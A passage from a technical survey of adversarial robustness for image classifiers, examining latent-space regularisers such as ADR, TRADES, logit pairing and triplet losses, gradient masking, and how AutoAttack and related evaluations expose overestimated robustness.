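Fixed weights of 1 also have different effects in different networks. If an attack shifts every feature by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.8 for a layer with 64 features and 3.2 for one with 1,024. The label loss does not depend on layer width in this way, so the same setting can make the feature terms dominant in one network and minor in another.

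### TRADES inside the objective

The smoothness loss is the TRADES penalty. With the published weights, the loss for one image, apart from global compactness and the optional confidence loss, is

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_a)\big)}_{\text{TRADES with } \beta = 1} \;-\; \log p_y(x_a) \;+\; \|f(x) - f(x_a)\|_p$$

ADR-TRADES also uses essentially the same attack as TRADES, although Bui and colleagues write the attack's divergence with the two predictions in the opposite order. When the confidence loss is on, as it is for the small CIFAR-10 network, ADR also includes the entropy of the clean prediction, which brings it even closer to the cross-entropy penalty that Zhang and colleagues originally wrote.

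The label loss on the attacked image also contains the same divergence, by the identity used earlier for feature scattering. Apart from the label-dependent term in that identity, the two label losses together contain the clean loss twice and the divergence once, which corresponds to TRADES with $\beta = 1/2$. The smoothness loss adds a second copy of the divergence, which raises the effective $\beta$ to 1. For the cat picture, the total rises from 1.49 to 2.31.

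ADR-TRADES differs from TRADES in its label loss on attacked images, its two compactness terms and, on one network, its confidence loss. Any of these could explain a difference in accuracy. ADR-ADV adds both the KL penalty and the compactness terms to standard adversarial training. Neither gain can be credited to compactness without an experiment that adds the terms separately.

### The ablation on MNIST

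Bui and colleagues started from standard adversarial training on MNIST and added one component at a time. They trained with a budget of 0.3 and attacked with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.325.

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 99.27 | 88.10 |
| + local compactness | 99.41 | 91.43 |
| + global compactness | 99.35 | 94.52 |
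| + clustering assumption | 99.36 | 94.96 |

The two compactness terms account for 6.4 of the 6.9 points gained, and the clustering losses for only 0.4. This is the best evidence in the paper for constraining features. However, the terms were added in only one order, with the KL penalty last, when little error remained to remove. If it had been added first, it might have produced much of the same gain. The table also does not support the concern that led to the global term, since local compactness alone raised both accuracies.

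The paper describes the last row as having both the smoothness and confidence losses switched on, but the supplement lists a confidence weight of 0 for MNIST.

At the training budget of 0.3, the full method improved standard adversarial training by 2.4 points, from 94.15% to 96.55%, and TRADES by 2.1 points, from 93.64% to 95.71%. Raising the attack's step size from 0.01 to 0.02 increased these gains to 4.0 and 3.8 points.

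Bui and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual digits. Around one clean digit, the network trained with local compactness had a smoother loss and kept the correct label, while the baseline predicted 1 or 4 for some nearby inputs. They also used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. With both compactness terms, attacked images formed groups in sparse regions away from the clean images, and their predictions had high entropy. Bui and colleagues suggest using this pattern to detect attacks. The separation is a little odd, because local compactness was meant to keep attacked features next to their clean copies. It may only reflect the layout produced by t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances.

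### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet and a small convolutional network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They tested both networks against untargeted and multi-targeted PGD attacks with 20 steps. The untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label, while the multi-targeted attack aims at each incorrect class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

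| Network and training | Clean (%) | Untargeted (%) | Multi-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, standard adversarial training | 67.86 | 33.12 | 18.73 |
| Small CNN, ADR-ADV | 69.09 | 37.67 | 22.58 |
| Small CNN, TRADES | 71.37 | 35.84 | 18.01 |
| Small CNN, ADR-TRADES | 69.00 | 39.68 | 26.70 |
| ResNet, standard adversarial training | 78.84 | 44.08 | 41.20 |
| ResNet, ADR-ADV | 78.43 | 44.72 | 41.43 |
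| ResNet, TRADES | 83.27 | 37.52 | 35.05 |
| ResNet, ADR-TRADES | 82.02 | 40.17 | 37.70 |

Robust accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but clean accuracy fell in three of them, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Only ADR-ADV on the small network improved both, so the abstract's claim of higher clean accuracy doesn't hold in general. The gains in robust accuracy were also smaller on the better network. ADR-ADV beat standard adversarial training under the untargeted attack by 4.6 points on the small CNN and by 0.6 points on the ResNet. Under the multi-targeted attack, the ResNet gain was 0.2 points, apparently from a single training run.

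For the small CNN, the untargeted attack gives far too high an estimate of robustness. An undefended version of the network kept 12.26% accuracy under this attack but 0% under the multi-targeted attack. All four trained versions also scored at least 13 points lower under the multi-targeted attack. ADR still kept its advantage, and its lead over TRADES grew from 3.8 to 8.7 points.

### A weak TRADES baseline

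In the ADR paper, TRADES reached 37.52% robust accuracy on the ResNet, 6.6 points less than standard adversarial training. In the TRADES paper, it was clearly the more robust of the two. Zhang and colleagues reached 37.71% with a ResNet-18 and a $\beta$ of only 0.2, and that network had 89.56% clean accuracy, about 6 points more than the TRADES baseline in the ADR paper. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at 82.41% clean accuracy, 52.76% under 20-step PGD and 48.37% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is nearly the same as that of the ADR paper's baseline, but its robust accuracy under PGD is 15 points higher.

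The network explains some of the difference. Bui et al. label it RN-34-10, which suggests a wide ResNet, but describe layers with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters. A network ten times as wide would have 160, 320 and 640 filters in its later layers. A narrow network would be less robust under any training method, but that wouldn't make TRADES perform worse than standard adversarial training.

The supplement argues that TRADES has no theoretical guarantee of beating standard adversarial training, because it trains on the images whose predictions change most rather than those with the highest label loss. It also cites two earlier papers in which TRADES didn't always do better, and attributes its performance to architecture and tuning. These are fair points about the ranking, but neither the paper nor the supplement gives the $\beta$ used for the TRADES baseline. ADR-TRADES, at 40.17%, was also less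 robust than standard adversarial training without any extra terms. Its 2.7-point gain over TRADES on the ResNet may therefore mostly reflect a badly tuned baseline.

### Moving the constrained layer

The compactness terms normally apply to the output of the last convolutional layer in the small CNN. Bui and colleagues also tried applying them to two earlier and two later layers, and attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD.

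| Layers before the cut | MNIST, untargeted (%) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, untargeted (%) | CIFAR-10, multi-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional | 93.88 | 68.78 | 36.46 | 21.99 |
| 3 convolutional | 94.38 | 69.17 | 37.05 | 22.44 |
| 4 convolutional | 95.06 | 69.08 | 37.06 | 22.44 |
| 4 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 94.38 | 69.39 | 37.31 | 22.87 |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 94.26 | 69.13 | 37.31 | 22.57 |

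The layer after the last convolution worked best on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, later layers did better by less than a point, while the whole method gained about 4 points. Bui and colleagues conclude that earlier layers work slightly worse and expect the choice of layer to matter more in larger networks. Later work addressed this question.

Moving the cut changes only the two compactness terms, because the label, confidence and smoothness losses depend on the network's output. The nearly constant accuracy could mean that compactness helps at any depth, or that the output losses produced most of the gain on CIFAR-10. A run with both compactness weights at zero would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports none for this dataset.

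### Tests with other gradient attacks

To rule out gradient masking, the supplement adds two attacks, again with 100 steps each. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) averages the gradient over successive steps. The results for the small CNN on CIFAR-10 are:

| Attack | Standard, untargeted (%) | ADR-ADV, untargeted (%) | Standard, multi-targeted (%) | ADR-ADV, multi-targeted (%) |
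|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.87 | 36.85 | 18.74 | 22.71 |
| BIM | 32.89 | 36.82 | 18.71 | 22.69 |
| MIM | 33.00 | 36.96 | 18.59 | 22.56 |

On MNIST, ADR-ADV also led under all three attacks, by 1.4 to 1.9 points in the untargeted tests. The results agree so closely because the attacks are nearly the same. All three follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, so a network with misleading gradients could withstand all of them. The tests show that ADR's lead doesn't depend on the random start or on stopping PGD early, but they can't rule out gradient masking. The multi-targeted attack is more informative because it changes the attack's objective. The paper contains no test with a gradient-free attack or with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had introduced earlier the same year.

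### The re-test with AutoAttack

The same group reported an AutoAttack result a year later in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021), which used ADR as a baseline for a new contrastive method. They trained a ResNet-20 and attacked it with 250 steps of PGD on the full test set and with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Their ablations also include networks trained with the label losses and the KL penalty but no feature terms, the comparison missing from the 2020 paper.

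| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-250 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.8 | 48.1 | 36.1 |
| TRADES | 76.1 | 51.9 | 36.3 |
| ADR | 76.8 | 51.5 | 38.6 |
| Label losses and KL penalty, weight 1 | 77.4 | 50.6 | 38.2 |
| Label losses and KL penalty, weight 2 | 75.4 | 53.0 | 40.0 |

ADR's robustness didn't collapse under AutoAttack, as feature scattering's had. ADR stayed 2.5 points ahead of standard adversarial training and 2.3 ahead of TRADES, although each AutoAttack figure is based on 1,000 images and so has a standard error of about 1.5 points. TRADES also performed much better than in 2020, with 51.9% accuracy under a longer attack.

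The KL penalty can account for almost all of ADR's gain. With a weight of 1, as in the original ADR, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.1 points without any feature terms. ADR scored 0.4 points higher than this, but its clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower. Increasing the KL weight also raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two KL-only networks, at ADR's clean accuracy of 76.8%, gives 51.3% accuracy under PGD and 38.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.5% and 38.6% for ADR. On this network, adding both compactness terms achieved about as much as a slightly larger KL weight would have.

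ADR looks better on CIFAR-100, where Bui and colleagues used a much smaller budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 colour levels. It reached 59.1% clean accuracy and 28.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.0% and 25.7% for TRADES. Their runs with the KL penalty alone were on CIFAR-10, so the cause of this gain is uncertain.

The KL penalty also helped less in larger networks. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points in a ResNet-18 and 0.8 points in a WRN-34-10. ADR's small gain on the 2020 ResNet fits this pattern.

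The 2021 paper also measured how compact ADR's features were. The measure was the average cosine distance between features of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between those in different classes, with attacked images included in both. A lower ratio means tighter classes relative to the gaps between them. The ratio was 0.64 for standard adversarial training and 0.63 for ADR, so the compactness terms had hardly tightened the classes by this measure. One reason may be the weak push between classes. Another may be that training reduced ADR's penalties partly by shrinking the features, which doesn't affect cosine distances.

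## Why weak attacks overrate latent regularisers

Under AutoAttack, ADR kept its lead over standard adversarial training, but feature scattering lost its lead. Such losses are common among methods that constrain features or logits, because a network can satisfy the constraint without becoming more robust. The network does become more robust if it keeps its features stable under every permitted perturbation. But it can also change so that the training attack no longer finds the perturbations that move its features, which is called gradient masking. The penalty is then small and a similar attack at test time also fails, even though adversarial examples still exist within the allowed perturbation size.

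### Saturated and squeezed logits

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

As the probability $p_y$ of the correct class approaches 1, every coefficient in the gradient approaches zero. This can happen without the network becoming more robust, because multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 raises its confidence but never changes the predicted class. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until the computer rounds it to zero.

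Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a defence that Atzmon and others published in 2019. Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs and 79.67% under Croce and Hein's self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

Squeezing the logits together makes the probabilities of the wrong classes nearly equal, so the gradient pushes all their logits up about equally, although the attacker needs only one of them to exceed the correct class's logit. The table shows both effects for the cat picture. One row uses its original logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, and the others multiply these by 0.01, 10 and 100.

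| Logits | Gradient on cat | Gradient on dog | Gradient on frog | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.02, 0 | −0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| 4, 2, 0 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 | $-2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | $-10^{-87}$ | $10^{-87}$ | $10^{-174}$ | −0.5 |

In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the cat's probability in the third row rounds to 1, so the gradient no longer pushes the cat logit down. In the last row all three gradients round to zero and PGD stops moving. In the first row the attack pushes equally towards frog and dog, even though dog is much closer. With ten classes, the push would be split among nine wrong classes. This may be one reason why targeted attacks did so much better than untargeted ones against feature scattering, which uses heavy label smoothing.

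### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The last column gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy. If $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$ are the logits in descending order, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both differences equally, so their ratio stays the same. For the cat picture, the loss is $-(4-2)/(4-0) = -0.5$. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when the attack succeeds, as with the attacked logits 2, 3 and 0, which give 0.33.

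The gradient on the pixels doesn't depend on the scale either. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the gradient on the dog logit from 0.25 to 0.0025, but it also makes each logit 100 times as sensitive to the pixels.

The CW loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it, but multiplying the logits does. For the cat picture, it is −2 at the original scale and −200 in the last row. Croce and Hein compared the CW loss with the ratio loss on 43 networks. Accuracy under attack was up to 21 points higher with the CW loss than with the ratio loss, and at most 5 points lower.

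An attack aimed at a particular wrong class $t$ needs a different denominator. If the target were frog, the formula above would give $-(4-0)/(4-0) = -1$, and would stay at −1 as long as frog ranked third. The targeted version therefore divides $z_y - z_t$ by $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$.

An attack that uses the ratio loss avoids the scale problem, but it still follows gradients. If the loss surface has many small peaks, or the gradient points away from the nearest adversarial example, the attack also needs many starting points, other step sizes or a search that uses no gradients.

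### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was an early case of a defence that weak attacks overrated. Kannan and colleagues claimed that their ImageNet network had 27.9% accuracy against attacks that aim at a randomly chosen wrong class with a budget of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network using ordinary PGD with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 in the defenders' own test code had already lowered accuracy significantly.

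Plots of the loss around test images showed why more steps helped the attacks. Pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier. Attacks took longer to converge on the paired network than on an undefended one, but at the full budget both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from unreleased networks. They had also trained the released network with the label loss on clean images only, although they mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

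Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination and two variants that need less computation. One, clean logit pairing, penalises the difference between the logits of two unaltered images. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the inventors of clean logit pairing meant it only to isolate the effect of pairing, and were surprised that it seemed to help even though the two images often belong to different classes. The other, logit squeezing, penalises large logits.

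The next table compares a default PGD attack with the strongest one Mosbach and colleagues ran. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the default attack used 40 steps and one start, while the strongest used 200 larger steps and 10,000 random starts. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the default attack used 10 steps and one start, while the strongest used 400 larger steps and 100 starts. "Half adversarial" training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

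| Training | MNIST, default (%) | MNIST, strongest (%) | CIFAR-10, default (%) | CIFAR-10, strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean label loss | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, half adversarial | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Half adversarial, no pairing | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
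| Fully adversarial, no pairing | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

The two low-compute variants offered almost no protection. On MNIST, the longer attack reduced the accuracy of clean logit pairing to 29.1% with one random start and to 4.1% with 10,000. For some images, only a few starts reached a high loss. One run of SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left the same network at 44.8% accuracy, so gradient-free tests can also miss gradient masking.

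Adversarial logit pairing did better than its reputation suggests. On CIFAR-10 it stayed about 3 points ahead of half-adversarial training under the strongest attack, though Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was real robustness or remaining distortion of the loss. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. When training there used only attacked images, pairing raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

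Part of pairing's effect may come from the size of the logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) treats the pairing term as a logit regulariser and separates out a scale factor common to all the logits. Training can lower the pairing penalty just by shrinking the logits, as it can with penalties on features. This brings the logits closer together, as in the first row of the cat-and-dog table.

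### Restricted hidden spaces and fixed class centres

Two later methods constrain where the features of each class may lie. Mustafa and others' 2019 method restricts the hidden space so that different classes occupy separate regions. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replace cross-entropy with the squared distance to a preset centre $\mu_y$ for the correct class:

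$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\|f(x) - \mu_y\|^2$$

They fix the centres before training and spread them as far apart as possible. They argue that cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger differences between logits, so features drift outwards and spread thinly. Robust training needs more samples than ordinary training, and densely packed features might provide enough samples locally.

Croce and Hein tested one network from Mustafa and others and two from Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

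| Test | Mustafa and others (%) | Pang, ResNet-32 (%) | Pang, ResNet-110 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.16 | 80.89 | 93.52 |
| Original robust accuracy | 32.32 | 55.0 | 31.4 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16 | 57.07 | 89.48 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, targeted logit ratio | 1.13 | 43.50 | 0.00 |
| FAB, smallest change that flips the label | 0.71 | 44.06 | 0.00 |
| Square, gradient-free | 33.91 | 49.73 | 35.82 |
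| All four combined | 0.28 | 43.48 | 0.00 |

Both of Pang and colleagues' networks use the centre loss, one with adversarial training and one without. The AutoAttack appendix doesn't label which is which, but judging by the accuracies, the ResNet-32 is almost certainly the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy of 43.48% is close to the 44.04% that standard adversarial training reached in a much larger network. The centre loss without adversarial training gave no robustness.

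The ResNet-110 shows the clearest saturation. Cross-entropy PGD lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, while an attack using the ratio loss fooled it on every image. The distance between the centres could explain this. An earlier method by Pang and others uses the negative squared distance to each centre as the logit. If the same rule applies here and two centres are 15 apart, an image at its own centre has a logit 225 higher for its own class than for the other, so the other class's probability rounds to zero.

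Pang and colleagues tested carefully by the standards of the time. They used five kinds of attack, including the gradient-free SPSA, and adapted the attacks to their loss. Their estimate of 31.4% robust accuracy was far more realistic than the 89.48% from cross-entropy PGD, but the true figure was 0%.

Saturation mattered less for Mustafa and others' network, because self-adjusting PGD cut its accuracy to 8.16% even with cross-entropy. The original attack had mostly been too weak. Defences without feature constraints were also overrated. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, and all but one scored below the published figure, 13 by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30.

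### Measuring the masking

Gomes recommended two direct measures of misleading gradients as an alternative to running ever stronger attacks. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by FGSM and by ten-step PGD, which is low when the first gradient poorly predicts the final direction. The other is the average cosine similarity between successive PGD perturbations. A third measure is the relative error of a linear approximation to the predicted class's logit.

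| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Feature scattering | Nine defences without signs of masking |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.48 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Similarity of successive PGD perturbations | 0.31 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Straight-line error | 2.01 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.021 | 0.009 to 0.012 |

The last row rules out vanishing gradients, the simplest explanation for why weak attacks overrate feature scattering. Its gradients are about twice as large as those of the other defences, but they point in directions that don't help the attack. Feature scattering also passed a common check for masking, because PGD with no limit on the perturbation reduced its accuracy to 0%, as it should for any network.

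A low similarity doesn't prove masking on its own. An undefended ResNet-18 scored only 0.06 on the first measure, even though PGD fooled it on every image. Gomes notes that the scores are meaningful only when compared with those of a known robust network of the same architecture.

### Attacks through the intermediate layers

AutoAttack targets only a network's final output. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) introduced an attack that also uses intermediate features. The attacker freezes the defended network and trains a small classifier, an averaging step followed by a linear layer, on the features of each block. The attack then combines the logits of one such classifier with the network's own, after dividing each set by the correct class's lead to remove differences in scale. It counts as successful only if the original network makes a mistake.

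The most useful features usually came from the second-last block, but in Mustafa et al.'s network they came from the sixth-last. A method that restricts hidden features can therefore still leave a weak point well before the output.

| CIFAR-10 defence | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | LAFEAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 |
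| Mustafa and others | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

This version of LAFEAT needs at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. It found slightly more adversarial examples than AutoAttack against all three defences, but the differences are much smaller than the gap between PGD and AutoAttack, so AutoAttack had already exposed nearly all of the overestimate for these defences. Yu and colleagues also varied four components of their attack across 14 defences. Adding latent features to any combination of the other three had the largest effect.

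They then tried the same idea as a defence by training the intermediate classifiers, along with the output, on attacked images. Clean accuracy rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under an untargeted version of LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) object in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that LAFEAT has to train new classifiers for every defence, although testers often don't have the training data. Their attack learns which starting directions work against a given network and stops iterating on images that look too hard to attack. It found lower robust accuracy than earlier methods on each of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

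### Unstable TRADES runs

TRADES can also produce gradient masking, although its best-known network lost only a few points under AutoAttack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$ and changed only the random seed. One run had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square attack alone reduced the second run's accuracy to 12.15%, a clear sign of masking.

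Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. The next table shows how many runs out of ten were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate reduced instability. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. The problem was also more common with more classes. With batches of 256 and $\beta = 1$, it appeared in one of six runs on CIFAR-10 and all ten on CIFAR-100. The common setting of $\beta = 6$ is therefore fairly safe, but a researcher who lowers $\beta$ to gain clean accuracy may end up with a masked network.

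To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked image $x'$, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (x + \delta - x')^\top \nabla_x L(x') = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 - (x' - x)^\top \nabla_x L(x')$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best point that the current gradient suggests. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each level of one colour value, and the budget is 8 levels. If the attack ended 8 levels up, that value contributes 0. If it ended 8 levels down, it contributes 32, because the attack stopped at the wrong end of the range.

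In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102. Accuracy on attacked training images suddenly approached accuracy on clean ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. The gradient of the KL penalty spiked in the same period, while the gradient of the label loss stayed steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network overfits to the training attack, and they suspect the label-free TRADES penalty is the cause. Their detailed evidence comes mainly from one random seed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

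Some runs recovered without help. Clean training accuracy dipped briefly, FOSC fell to nearly zero, and the masking disappeared. The remedy imitates this recovery when FOSC passes a threshold, and forces a large update by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also never saves a network from an epoch with high FOSC, because researchers often keep the network with the best PGD accuracy, and masking raises that accuracy.

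| CIFAR-100 runs, $\beta = 3$ | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 |
| Unstable | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 |
| Same seeds as unstable, with the remedy | 52.90 | 24.50 | 19.99 |

The remedy restored robust accuracy to the level of the stable runs but lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Adversarial weight perturbation, an established method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, didn't solve the problem.

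### What a credible test includes

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, and they found a case where its standard settings were too weak. A defence with a discontinuous activation function had 20.44% accuracy against AutoAttack's single run of Square, but ten runs with twice as many queries reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Reporting each component's result requires no extra computation and helps to reveal masking. On an unmasked network, PGD with cross-entropy should succeed nearly as often as the attack with the ratio loss, and more often than Square. If it doesn't, the tester should try more random starts and a range of step sizes, and count an image as robust only if every run fails on it.

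A defence with an unusual mechanism also needs to be tested with an attack aimed at that mechanism, such as the noise-averaging AutoAttack that Stalder and colleagues used in 2026. For a latent regulariser, that means an attack through the constrained layer, as in LAFEAT.

The tester should also compare a method like ADR with a baseline that has the same KL penalty and is tuned to similar clean accuracy. Both should be trained with several random seeds, and each run checked for gradient masking before the results are averaged. With Li and colleagues' default settings on CIFAR-100, a single TRADES run had a seven in ten chance of producing a masked network, which almost any new method would have beaten under AutoAttack.

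## Constraints on classes, relations and whole feature distributions

Matching each image with its own attacked copy limits how far an attack can move the features, but it doesn't move the decision boundary away from them. Some regularisers therefore arrange the classes in feature space so that an attack must move an image's features further to change its predicted label. Others constrain how similar the images in a batch are to one another, or how the features of all attacked images are distributed. Global compactness in ADR was a weak constraint on classes, and feature scattering used a whole batch to choose its attacks.

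Three images with two features each are enough to compare most of these losses. In this example, the attack moves only cat A's feature vector, turning it towards the dog's.

| Image | Clean features | Attacked features |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| Cat B | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(0.8, 0.6)$ |
| Dog | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

All the feature vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors. The attack raises cat A's similarity to the dog from 0 to 0.8 and its similarity to cat B from 0.8 to 0.96.

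### Triplet losses

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) plotted the penultimate-layer features of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In an undefended network, PGD moved the features of truck images into the middle of the cluster of clean bird images. Adversarial training separated some of the attacked truck images from the bird images, but most stayed inside the cluster.

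Their remedy, triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), compares three images at a time. The anchor $a$ is an attacked image, the positive $p$ is a different, clean image of the same class, and the negative $n$ is a clean image of another class. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + m,\; 0\big), \qquad D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u^\top v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The loss is zero when the negative is at least the margin $m$ further from the anchor than the positive is. For attacked cat A, cat B is at a distance of 0.04 and the dog at 0.2, so a margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.14. For clean cat A, the distances are 0.2 and 1, so the loss is zero. Because of the absolute value, features that point in opposite directions also have a distance of zero. This is harmless in layers whose outputs can't be negative, and such layers are common in image classifiers.

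TLA adds this loss and a small penalty on the length of the features to the label loss on attacked images. PGD still maximises only the label loss, because including the triplet term would slow the attack. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used the same wide ResNet and settings as Mądry and colleagues. The PGD column below gives accuracy against 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts. Croce and Hein measured the AutoAttack accuracy.

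| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.21 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79 | 45.98 | – |
| TLA, random negative | 81.02 | 45.55 | – |
| TLA, clean anchor | 86.19 | 49.15 | – |
| TLA | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |

TLA's lead over standard adversarial training shrank from 4.8 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Results for the individual attacks showed little sign of gradient masking, since the gradient-free Square attack was much weaker than self-adjusting PGD. Square left 56.98% accuracy, while self-adjusting PGD left 49.65% with cross-entropy and 47.44% with the targeted logit-ratio loss.

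The choice of negative matters because most images of other classes are already far enough away to give zero loss. TLA therefore takes the closest one in a batch of candidates. Much of the benefit appears only when PGD is restarted. Without restarts, random negatives gave 49.94% accuracy and close ones 51.59%. With 20 restarts, the gap grew from 1.7 points to 4.5. Robustness was best with 500 to 1,000 candidates, and searching 2,000 tripled the time per training step.

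The features changed less than the plots suggest. Mao and colleagues measured the average distance between misclassified attacked images and clean images of the class the network mistook them for, then divided it by the average distance between clean images within that class. On MNIST, this ratio rose from 1.31 with standard adversarial training to 1.85 with TLA, but on CIFAR-10 it rose only from 1.05 to 1.09, so successful attacks on CIFAR-10 still ended up close to the wrong class. On Tiny ImageNet, TLA improved robust accuracy by only 1.2 points.

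*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) had proposed a triplet loss a few months earlier. That loss measures the distance between outputs of the last fully connected layer as the largest difference in any one entry. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet term for invariance attacks. These attacks change an image's true class without changing the network's prediction, so keeping features fixed is the wrong response.

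### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares the anchor with every other image in the batch at once. In its usual supervised form it is

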